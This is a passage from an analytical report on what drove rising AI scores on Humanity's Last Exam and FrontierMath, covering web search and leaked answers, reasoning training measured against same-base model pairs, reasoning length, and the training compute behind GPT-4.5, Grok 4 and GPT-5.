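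The organizers of HLE required that the answer to every question be hard to find by searching the web. After the release, Phan and colleagues compared models with and without search. They marked a question as potentially searchable if a model answered it correctly only with search, then reviewed the marked questions by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find with a web search.

That audit used the tools of early 2025, which were versions of GPT-4o with search and Perplexity's Sonar models. An agent that reads for half an hour may answer questions that those models could not answer with a quick search. The audit also makes HLE a poor guide to the value of search in general, because the organizers removed questions that search solved easily and so lowered the gain that any later agent could show.

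### How much leaked answers contribute

Han and colleagues at Scale AI, one of HLE's two organizers, measured contamination in May and June 2025. They recorded every page the three Perplexity agents retrieved and looked for copies of HLE on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Users had uploaded unprotected copies there. Each agent retrieved such a copy for 80 to 86 questions, about 3.4% of the test.

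Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on those questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. The questions might have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the copies gave each agent about 12 correct answers, or half a point of its total score. The copies therefore can't explain why search tripled Sonar Deep Research's score.

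Other sites may hold copies too. In a further run, the agents could use only pages dated before HLE's release. Scores were lower than in the unrestricted runs, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research, but still well above those without search. A substantial part of the benefit therefore came from older material, which can't have been copied from the published test. The rest came from later pages, which could include leaked answers, discussions of the questions, or new research on the same subjects. Perplexity's date filter also depends on the dates that pages carry, and many pages lack them.

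Wang and colleagues also looked for leaks outside Hugging Face, using another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to check whether any page the Tongyi agent had read contained direct evidence of the answer. It flagged three of the 149 HLE questions, all of which the agent got right. Without those three, the agent would have answered 34 correctly, still 11 more than with search switched off. The flagged leaks can account for at most 2 of the 9.4 points. The detector does miss some leaks, as it found 83% of those that human reviewers identified in another medical test.

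Wang and colleagues put the inflation on HLE at up to 4%, which is hard to reconcile with three leaked answers. Their estimate may rest on weaker evidence. For 72 questions, a search returned links to sites that host datasets or exam questions, and the agent got 29% of these questions right, compared with 21% of the other 77. With such small groups, chance could easily produce that gap. A link to a dataset site also helps the agent only if it finds the answer there, and on two of the study's six tests, accuracy was lower when such links appeared.

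Search agents find the answers to older tests far more often. On MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exam questions, the Tongyi agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical licensing exam questions. But its accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without, so even frequent leaks barely raised the score of a model that could already answer nearly all the questions. Leaks could raise HLE scores more, because models still miss many of its questions, and more copies will probably appear the longer it stays public.

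### Blocklists and their limits

Developers can block sites that are likely to contain the answers. OpenAI did this for GAIA after finding that the benchmark's answers had leaked widely, but its announcement of deep research mentions no such measure for HLE. HLE's questions had been public for less than two weeks, so few copies can have existed. By 2026 the risk of leaked answers was greater, and Anthropic combined a blocklist with a second model that looked for them in Mythos Preview's transcripts. This check could slightly understate the gain from tools, because Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong even where the model might have solved the question by itself.

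A blocklist covers only the sites its creators know about. Benchmark organizers often include a canary string, distinctive text that lets developers detect the test and keep it out of training data. Han and colleagues found uploads of HLE from which users had removed this string. They recommend several layers of protection, including filtering sites, searching retrieved text for the exact wording of test questions, and publishing logs.

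Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't solve the problem either. Valyu, a company whose agent seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, which takes its questions from PubMed articles. Wang and colleagues would rather give every agent the same closed collection of documents. This would make agents comparable and keep them from finding the answer key, though the results would be weaker evidence of how they perform on the open web.

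### Search on FrontierMath

FrontierMath's answers are private, so an agent is much less likely to find them online. Any gain from search should come from mathematical literature, and the best evidence for such a gain comes from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its runs on Tiers 1–3 to see which problems any model had solved. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that, of the 290 problems, ChatGPT agent solved 14 that no other system had. It was the only system in the pool with web search. GPT-5 had twice as many runs but solved only one problem that no other system had.

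Epoch AI attributes this to the kind of knowledge the problems require. None can be solved just by looking up a fact, but some require adapting an obscure result. Search would then make different problems solvable without necessarily raising the average score. In a typical single run, ChatGPT agent solved 27% of the problems, and GPT-5 solved 29% without search. The explanation remains untested, because the two systems differ in more than search, and because OpenAI, which had access to most of the solutions, ran ChatGPT agent itself. The agent's search logs would show whether it found a useful paper for each of the 14 problems.

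GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. Epoch AI's account leaves open whether the model found the preprint on the web or had learned of it in pre-training.

It is reasonable to call this a shortcut. Authors judge a problem's difficulty by the solution they have in mind, and Epoch AI placed this one in the tier for research-level mathematics. If a published result already covered much of that solution, the problem was easier than its tier suggests for anyone who knew the result, and the model's correct answer is weak evidence that it could have carried out the intended argument.

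But mathematicians also normally check whether someone has already proved what they need, and nobody discounts a proof because it cites an old lemma. The preprint also predates FrontierMath by more than a decade, so it falls outside Han and colleagues' definition of contamination. Unlike the copies of HLE on Hugging Face, it didn't contain the question and its answer. The model had to see that the result applied, a connection the problem's author, a specialist, had missed, and then compute the answer from it.

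Which view matters more depends on what the score is used for. A mathematician who wants help with a problem gains as much from a forgotten preprint as from a new argument. This solution is weaker evidence for someone predicting whether models can solve problems without useful literature. It accounts for one of the 48 problems, or about two points of GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%.

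## Pairs of models built on the same base

Most of the rise on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) happened without search or code, so the models themselves must have improved. But pre-training, reasoning training and answer length probably all changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and we can't tell from the two scores alone how much each change contributed.

A same-base pair is two models, or two settings of one model, that share the same pre-trained model but differ in reasoning training or in how long they reason. Since both start with the same knowledge, a larger pre-training run can't explain why one scores higher. Such pairs are therefore the best public evidence on whether a new method or greater scale raised the scores. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by giving one base model several amounts of reasoning training and testing every version at several reasoning lengths, but outsiders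 have to rely on the models companies release and what they disclose about them.

The first prominent pair is GPT-4o and o1. Epoch AI calls GPT-4o the likely predecessor of o1, which did far better on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to the compute OpenAI had already used to train the base model.

### The gain expressed as training compute

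Ten points are easy to gain on some tests and very hard on others. To put the improvements on one scale, Epoch AI converts them into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pre-training compute would have had to grow to produce the same improvement without reasoning training. The calculation has four steps:

1. For one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, collect each model's pre-training compute and its score on one benchmark.
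2. Fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, that gives the expected score for any amount of pre-training compute.
3. Find the point where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute there.
4. Divide that compute by what the developer actually used to pre-train the base model.

A simple curve of this kind is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C)),

where C is the pre-training compute and a and b are the fitted numbers. If the base model lies on the curve with score s₀ and the reasoning model has score s, the gain works out to

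gain = 10^((logit s − logit s₀) / b), with logit x = ln(x / (1 − x)).

Suppose the base model scores 50% and the reasoning model 75%, which correspond to logits of 0 and about 1.1. If ten times as much compute raises the logit by 1.1, the gain is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. If the curve is half as steep, the same 25 points are equivalent to a hundredfold increase, and if it is twice as steep, to about a threefold increase. The result depends heavily on the slope, which Epoch AI has to estimate from a small number of models.

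On GPQA Diamond, a selection of the GPQA science questions, Epoch AI found a gain of about 9x from GPT-4o to o1. It repeated the calculation with other OpenAI reasoning models and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. It also used two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 (hard high-school competition problems) and OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems for an American olympiad qualifier). The estimates lie between 1x and 100x, with a central value of around 10x. On these benchmarks, reasoning training was plausibly a bigger advance than the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models.

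The estimate could be too low. The models in a family also improved through better data and algorithms, so a curve of their scores against compute is steeper than compute alone would make it. In the example above, if compute alone raised the logit by only 0.8 per factor of ten, the gain would be about 24x instead of 10x. The estimate could also be too high, because the models may have seen some of the test questions in training, and a reasoning model may have had a better base than Epoch AI assumed.

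The gain also varies with the model and the benchmark. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 64,000 tokens, it was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH level 5, while Claude gained more on MATH. The reasoning models did no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had pairs. There was little improvement on a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, or on one of creative writing. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that reasoning training works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. FrontierMath fits that description almost perfectly, as do HLE's mathematics questions, but many other HLE questions don't because they depend on a rare fact.

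Epoch AI had too few data points to fit a curve for DeepSeek, Qwen or Grok, but some indirect evidence suggests that the gain wasn't limited to OpenAI and Anthropic. Three companies reached about the same level with the same kind of training, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists index scores of 142.3 for o1, 141.7 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 and 141.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 thinking tokens.

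### Better reasoning and longer reasoning

A tenfold saving in pre-training compute does not include the cost of using the model. Reasoning models write much more text, and users pay for it with every question. If most of the gain comes from this extra text, the developer has moved much of the cost from training to use.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking off or with several token budgets, so Epoch AI could roughly separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer reasoning. It divided the gain with thinking by the gain without it and found that the two contributed about equally. If the total gain were 10x, each would account for a factor of about 3.2, since 3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10.

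However, even with thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI mentions this problem, but its division of the improvement still counts the benefit of the extra text as an effect of training. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord corrected for it with the same data. He plotted each model's accuracy against the logarithm of its output length and drew a line through the points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He used the line to estimate what Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score if its answers were as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The gap between that estimate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the effect of training at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

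| Benchmark | Effect of training at equal length | Effect of longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the base model's, which is nearly five doublings, so each doubling added 5 or 6 points. This effect of length explains most of the disagreement with Epoch AI. If answers are still twice as long as the base model's with thinking switched off, the extra length alone adds about 6 points on Ord's line, as much as the training effect he found. Epoch AI's method assigns both to training. It also divides the gain into factors of compute, while Ord divides it into percentage points.

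A straight line can't continue past a score of 100%. The choice of line matters more on Mock AIME than on the other two tests. Ord reports that with any reasonable S-shaped curve, training still accounts for the smaller share.

### Why the split depends on the order

The 6 points are what training adds at short length, and the 28 points are what extra length then adds to the trained model. The gains could also be measured in the other order, by first letting the base model write more and then training it. The following table shows the four scores involved on MATH level 5, where s is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score and x is the number of points it would gain from writing 30 times as much.

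| Model | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | s | s + x |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | s + 6 | s + 34 |

In the second order, length contributes x points and training contributes 34 − x. If the base model gains nothing from extra length, because it repeats itself or stops early, x is zero and training accounts for all 34 points. Training's share runs from 6 points to 34, depending on the order and on the base model's score with extra length. Ord's charts don't contain that score, since they have only one point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

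A common compromise is to average the results from the two orders. With x at zero, that gives 20 points for training and 14 for length. But the average doesn't show why the order matters, which is that most of the gain needs both changes. Training teaches the model to use a long answer, and without the long answer most of what it learned has no effect. Ord accepts this, and describes longer reasoning as something the training makes possible. His numbers are most useful for predicting how much of the improvement remains when a user cuts the trained model back to short answers, which is only a small part.

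*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring the missing score by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3, at equal total token budgets. A model that writes short answers can make many attempts with the tokens used by one long answer, and the comparison counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH collection, the models with and without thinking scored about the same. The thinking models did better on the 2024 AIME, and their advantage was larger on the 2025 AIME.

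Repeated attempts can therefore replace long reasoning on fairly easy problems, provided that someone can identify the correct attempt. HLE and FrontierMath accept one answer per run, so a model with twenty different answers has to choose among them, and choosing well requires much of the skill that reasoning training develops. Correct answers are also rarer among attempts at the harder tests, and a model that never finds the answer gains nothing by trying again.

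The gap may be larger on the 2025 AIME because its problems were harder and required more sophisticated reasoning, or because the models had seen fewer of them in training. Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, which is evidence against it being harder, but they don't decide between the two explanations.

### Thinking on and off in Humanity's Last Exam

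All these estimates come from tests that are much easier than HLE or FrontierMath, and difficulty affects how much reasoning helps. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B on 160 problems at low and high reasoning effort. Overall accuracy rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%. On the third of the problems that people found hardest, the number of correct answers rose from 28 to 36 out of 52, while the extra effort gave no significant advantage on the easiest third.

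The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives HLE scores for two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in three modes. DeepSeek describes Non-think as fast and intuitive, High as deliberate analysis, and Max as reasoning at full capacity. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token, and V4-Flash is smaller. Both models read only text, so their HLE scores very probably come from the text-only subset. The scores are percentages from DeepSeek's own tests.

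| Test | Flash, Non-think | Flash, High | Flash, Max | Pro, Non-think | Pro, High | Pro, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, without tools | 8.1 | 29.4 | 34.8 | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| HLE, with search and Python | – | 40.3 | 45.1 | – | 44.7 | 48.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 23.1 | 28.9 | 34.1 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
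| HMMT, February 2026 (student competition) | 40.8 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex (especially hard competition problems) | 1.0 | 19.1 | 33.0 | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |

Switching from Non-think to High adds 21.3 points for Flash and 26.8 points for Pro on HLE without tools. By comparison, scores on the full set rose 22.6 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In Non-think mode, both DeepSeek models score about what o1 did on the text-only subset in early 2025, even though DeepSeek built them more than a year later. Any pre-training improvements DeepSeek had made by then added very little to HLE scores in Non-think mode.

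Size affected scores far less than the mode did. In Non-think mode, the two models differ by only 0.4 points on HLE, which is well within chance. The larger model, Pro, leads by 5.1 points in High mode, more than three times the standard error of the difference, and by 2.9 points in Max mode, about twice the standard error. Pro evidently stores many more facts, because its Non-think score on SimpleQA-Verified is nearly double that of Flash, but this knowledge helped on HLE only when the model could reason with it. Scale and reasoning training reinforce each other here, as training and length do in Ord's data, so the share of the gain credited to each again depends on which is counted first.

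The equal scores in Non-think mode call for some caution. In this mode, Pro, the larger model, scored nine points lower than the smaller one on the HMMT problems, which probably doesn't reflect their relative mathematical ability. Pro may have written shorter answers. If so, its Non-think score on HLE also understates the benefit of its larger size.

The scores in the different modes are fairly good evidence that memorization of HLE's public answers was not the main source of the 38%. A model that had memorized an answer should often be able to state it at once, but both V4 models got more than 90% of the questions wrong when they had to answer quickly. The evidence isn't conclusive, because longer reasoning also helps a model recall things, as Pro's 13-point gain on SimpleQA-Verified shows.

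The Max scores help settle whether very long reasoning lowers accuracy, which the HLE Contributors Consortium's comparison of different questions left open. DeepSeek gave both models the same questions at High, with a context limit of 128,000 tokens, and at Max, with a limit of 384,000, and both were more accurate at Max. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), on a later model with a finer effort setting, reports that accuracy and output length both rise steadily with the setting. The step to Max added 5.4 points for Flash and 3.2 for Pro, far less than the first step.

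Apex is the most informative test in the table for FrontierMath, because it also consists of very hard mathematics problems with checkable final answers. V4-Pro solved almost none of them in Non-think mode and more than a third in Max mode. The gain may not be the same size on FrontierMath, which requires far more specialized mathematics than competitions do, but the pattern resembles the jump in FrontierMath scores when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra doesn't help separate the causes, because it gives only each model's best result at any effort level, such as 83.0% on the corrected Tier 4 for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

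### Differences besides reasoning

An ideal pair of models would differ only in reasoning training or reasoning length. All the available pairs also differ in other ways, so some comparisons overestimate the effect of reasoning and others underestimate it.

OpenAI has not disclosed which base it used for o1 or o3. Epoch AI thinks it very possible that o3 started from GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o. In that case, some of the apparent gain from reasoning training would come from better pre-training, and the estimate of o3's compute-equivalent gain would be too high. The Claude pair may not share a base either. Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which could mean anything from a little extra training to a new base. Ord points out that an improved base wouldn't weaken his conclusion, because reasoning training would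 then have contributed even less at equal length than the 4 to 9 points he found.

DeepSeek R1 is publicly known to be V3 with reasoning training added. But DeepSeek had partly distilled V3 from an early version of R1 built on the older V2.5, meaning it trained V3 on that model's output. V3 had therefore already learned some of R1's behavior, so the gap between their scores understates what reasoning training adds to an ordinary model. The gap also doesn't measure reinforcement learning alone, because R1's training included worked examples for the model to imitate.

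Comparing the V4 modes avoids the problem of an unknown base but measures something narrower. According to NVIDIA, which hosts the model, DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for different domains, using examples and reinforcement learning, and then merged them into one model by distillation. Non-think is a mode of that finished model. Its 8% on HLE is therefore the score of a reasoning-trained model that has to be brief, and the raw base model might do better or worse. V4's two scores would fill only the bottom row of the table for Claude.

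DeepSeek's test settings differed between modes as well. In Non-think mode, the prompt and answer together had to fit into 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek asked the model to reason step by step on HLE, so it presumably wrote some reasoning even in this mode, and some answers may have been cut off. For V4-Pro in Max mode, DeepSeek used a different prompt to request a rigorous proof that the answer was right. That prompt could account for part of the 3.2 points Pro gained in the step up to Max mode. Flash kept the ordinary prompt and gained more from the same step, which suggests that the prompt didn't matter much. DeepSeek also penalized long answers less when training Max mode, so the step involves a change in training as well as in the length limit.

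A later release suggests that post-training can still raise scores when a model already reasons at full length. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, the hosting company FriendliAI's copy of DeepSeek's results, lists 42.7% on HLE without tools for the August version of V4-Pro, up from 37.7% for the preview. Flash rose from 34.8% to 37.8%. If DeepSeek kept the same base, which the figures alone don't establish, these gains of 5 and 3 points came from better post-training. The same update raised V4-Pro's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, from 12.8% to 62.7%, so DeepSeek evidently put most of its effort into work with tools.

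### What the base model could already do

That such a small amount of additional training has such a large effect suggests that the base model may already have had the skill. On this view, the model learns during pre-training to check a result, drop a failed approach or break a problem into parts, because people do all of this in the text it learns from. Reasoning training would then mostly teach the model when to use these abilities.

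Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this idea by trying to turn base models into reasoning models without retraining them. They used nine pairs with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. For each pair they proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded the reasoning model's internal activations, the numbers that it computes while writing, and had a program sort its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as verifying an intermediate result or setting a subgoal.
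2. For each kind, they searched for a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that makes the base model write that kind of sentence when they add it to the base model's own activations.
3. They let the base model solve problems while the reasoning model ran alongside. Where both would have written the same next token, they didn't intervene. Where the two disagreed, they looked up which kind of step the reasoning model was taking and added the matching vector to the base model.

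They then measured how much of the gap between the two models' scores this hybrid closed. If the base model solves 40% of a test and the reasoning model 80%, a hybrid that solves 70% closes three quarters of the gap.

The hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average in the four pairs where the developers had used only reinforcement learning, although Venhoff and colleagues steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens. So few vectors can't store the answers, so the base model must have supplied most of the knowledge and technique. The hybrids closed only 11% of the gap in the four pairs where the reasoning model had learned by imitating R1's written solutions. Those models had apparently acquired ways of reasoning that their bases lacked.

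The 76% overstates what the base model can do alone, because the hybrid needs the finished reasoning model at every step to decide when to intervene and with which vector. Without that help, the base model has the abilities but doesn't use them well, so longer output alone would achieve little. The result therefore doesn't make reasoning training unimportant. If a model knows how to check its work but almost never does, learning when to check may account for most of the points it gains.

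It is also doubtful that the result applies to the models that raised the scores on HLE and FrontierMath. The study tested models with at most 32 billion parameters on school-level and competition mathematics. Leading developers also don't rely on reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI says that o1 was also trained on reasoning examples, and DeepSeek used both methods for R1 and V4. The one pair in the study with such a mixture, built around Alibaba's QwQ-32B, closed only about 20% of the gap. Much of a typical commercial reasoning model's skill may therefore be absent from its base model, even if that skill came from examples that another model wrote.

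The comparisons at equal token budgets have led to a similar dispute. Yue and colleagues, whose work Shojaee and colleagues cite, found that a base model with enough attempts eventually solves as many problems as its reasoning-trained counterpart, and they questioned whether reinforcement learning produces any new reasoning. The MATH500 results are consistent with that finding. Shojaee and colleagues then used puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly, so that they could test harder cases without the risk of leaked answers. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks between three pegs. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

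On the simplest puzzles, the models without thinking did at least as well as the thinking models and used fewer tokens. At medium difficulty, the thinking models did better, and the others could no longer catch up through repeated attempts with the same total compute. Beyond a certain difficulty, both kinds failed completely. The medium-difficulty results are the strongest evidence in these studies that reasoning training does more than bring out solutions the base model would have found with a few more tries. In a long derivation, such as the solution to a FrontierMath problem, a new attempt is likely to contain a new error, so a model that corrects its errors has an advantage that grows with the number of steps.

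The failure on the hardest puzzles is less informative about mathematics. The models had to write out every move, and a tower of 15 disks needs 32,767 of them. Even at three tokens per move, the list would exceed the 64,000 tokens the models could write. The token limit can't be the whole explanation, because the thinking models began to write less as the puzzles approached the point of failure, with plenty of room left. Even so, a mathematician who knows the rule for moving the disks doesn't need to list the moves, and an answer on FrontierMath can be a program that computes the result.

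Models have also become much better at answering without written reasoning, which no same-base pair can explain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra when they must answer immediately. GPT-5.5 scored 64% on GPQA Diamond and 39% on a set of 897 competition mathematics problems, while Astra scored 89% and 77%. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond with reasoning, so written reasoning now adds only about seven points there. Astra seems to carry out some steps before its first token that earlier models had to write down. Larger pre-training could have caused this, and so could reasoning training that lastingly improved the model's first guess. OpenAI attributes Astra to advances in both.

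## GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5, and where the extra compute went

Comparing models built on the same base keeps pre-training fixed, so it can't show how more pre-training would have affected scores. Three 2025 releases help show this because their developers put extra compute into different stages of training. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 much more pre-training than GPT-4 and no reasoning training. xAI says it put the extra compute for Grok 4 into reasoning training. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. If scores depended only on total training compute, GPT-5 should have scored lower than GPT-4.5.

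### GPT-4.5 and more pre-training

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* treats pre-training and reasoning as two separate ways to improve a model. More pre-training gives a model better intuition and a more accurate picture of the world. OpenAI counts GPT-4.5 as an example of scaled-up pre-training, and o1 and o3-mini as examples of scaled-up reasoning. According to the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the later stages of GPT-4.5's training resembled those of GPT-4o, so the two models should differ mostly in pre-training.

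OpenAI didn't say how much compute it used for GPT-4.5, but Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* relays estimates of about ten times as much as for GPT-4. Pre-training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. Five times the parameters and twice the text would therefore give a factor of ten, though the five and the two are guesses.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that reasoning training, too, is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If both estimates were right and held for every test, GPT-4.5 should have improved on its predecessor about as much as o1 improved on GPT-4o. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%.

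More pre-training made GPT-4.5 better. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimated how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, using Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so improvements in method should have had little effect on the comparison. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the resulting trend, assuming it used ten times GPT-4's compute.

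But GPT-4.5 did not improve where OpenAI most needed it to. *Where have the really big AI models gone*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster". At the release, according to Interconnects, OpenAI emphasized fewer hallucinations and better emotional intelligence, neither of which helps much with a long calculation in algebraic geometry.

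None of this evidence comes from HLE or FrontierMath, so it supports only an indirect comparison with o1 and o3-mini on those tests. The closest substitute is a comparison of DeepSeek's two V4 models. The larger one had far more factual knowledge but scored no higher on HLE when both had to answer briefly. If GPT-4.5 behaved similarly, most of its additional knowledge would have gone unused on HLE for lack of reasoning.

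### Grok 4 and more reasoning training

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) says that the company scaled up pre-training for Grok 3 and then reinforcement learning for Grok 4. It ran the reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. The run used over ten times as much compute as before, and xAI also made the training six times as efficient. R&D World reported that Elon Musk said at the launch that Grok 4 had received 100 times as much training as Grok 2, with a tenfold increase at each step. Co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as any rival model.

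Outsiders can't check these claims, because xAI's post gives neither the total compute nor the size of the model. The post is also unclear about whether the tenfold increase in compute includes the sixfold gain in efficiency. If it does, the processors did less than twice as much work as before. If it doesn't, the effective increase was about sixtyfold. xAI also collected checkable problems from many fields besides mathematics and coding, so Grok 4 had different practice material as well as more of it.

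Grok 4 scored 25.4% on HLE without tools and 38.6% with web search and code, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model on the same question in parallel and combines their findings, reached 44.4%. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports Musk's claim that the copies choose an answer by "comparing notes" rather than by majority vote.

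Of Grok 4 Heavy's 44.4%, 19 points came from tools and parallel copies. Training contributed to them too, because xAI had used reinforcement learning to teach Grok 4 to use tools, which it had not done for Grok 3. Grok 4's score without tools is the one to compare with other models' scores without tools. An outside test gave it a similar score, 24.5%, on the public leaderboard that the University of Sydney cited in January 2026.

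xAI preferred a higher number and announced that Heavy was the first model to score 50.7%, on the text-only subset. The 44.4% is for the full set. Text-only questions make up about 86% of the test, so if both scores came from the same setup, Heavy's accuracy on the questions with images was only

(44.4 − 0.86 × 50.7) / 0.14 ≈ 6%.

That is close to what guessing on the multiple-choice questions would give. Either Heavy could hardly use the images, or xAI allowed more computation in the text-only run.

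The same post charts accuracy on the text-only questions as training compute grew, and xAI describes the gains as smooth. This curve is better evidence of the effect of reasoning training than a comparison of Grok 2, which scored 3.0%, with Grok 4, because xAI expanded both pre-training and reasoning training between the two. The curve comes from one training run, so the pre-trained model stays the same throughout.

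FrontierMath provides a check on Grok 4's performance because xAI didn't have the problems. Epoch AI ran Grok 4 twice on Tiers 1–3 and got 14% and 12%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The following table compares Grok 4 with the OpenAI models released just before and just after it. The FrontierMath scores are all for the 290 private problems of v1, with Epoch AI's smaller token budget. The HLE scores are very probably all for the full set.

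| Model | HLE, without tools | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 20.3% | about 10% |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 25.4% (xAI), 24.5% (leaderboard) | 14% and 12% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 25.3% | 25% |

If Ba's claim was right, Grok 4 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. It led o3 by about five points on HLE and by two to four on FrontierMath, where the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points. GPT-5 came out a month later and tied with Grok 4 on HLE, but its FrontierMath score was 11 points above Grok 4's better run, more than three times the standard error. The amount of reasoning training evidently doesn't determine the score by itself. OpenAI may have had better math practice problems or training methods. The token limit may also have hurt Grok 4 more than GPT-5.

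Over the two runs, Grok 4 solved six problems that no other model in Epoch AI's tests had solved. Epoch AI judged the model a "clear—but incremental" step forward overall. It noted that exponential increases in training have always produced only linear gains, and doubted that scaling up current reinforcement learning would soon produce a system able to do a mathematician's job. xAI paid for the evaluation but had no control over the text.

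### GPT-5 and less training compute

OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations) of pre-training to continue the pattern. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

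According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. The methods behind reasoning models then made later training far more productive, so that tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pre-training, at a hundredth of the cost. Suppose, for example, that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further. With the new methods, a developer could get about the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. That cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million, so a developer could outperform GPT-4.5 and still spend less.

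OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Each attempt in reinforcement learning takes more compute with a larger model, and the developer also needs suitable problems, which take time to design and collect. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. By Epoch AI's account, OpenAI extended the training of a smaller model as far as it could and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025.

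This account is an inference by outsiders. The dollar figures are illustrative, and the tenfold saving comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark. It is also unclear which compute to count. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training text, part of that model's compute arguably counts toward GPT-5's total. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. Using press reports of OpenAI's projections, Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5, including experiments, therefore probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

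GPT-5's scores of about 25% on both tests are good evidence that a model doesn't need the largest training run to get the highest score, but not that compute had stopped mattering. OpenAI needed many experiments to find out which training methods worked, and estimates of the final run don't include the compute those experiments used. Part of what looks like a better method therefore depended on that extra compute.

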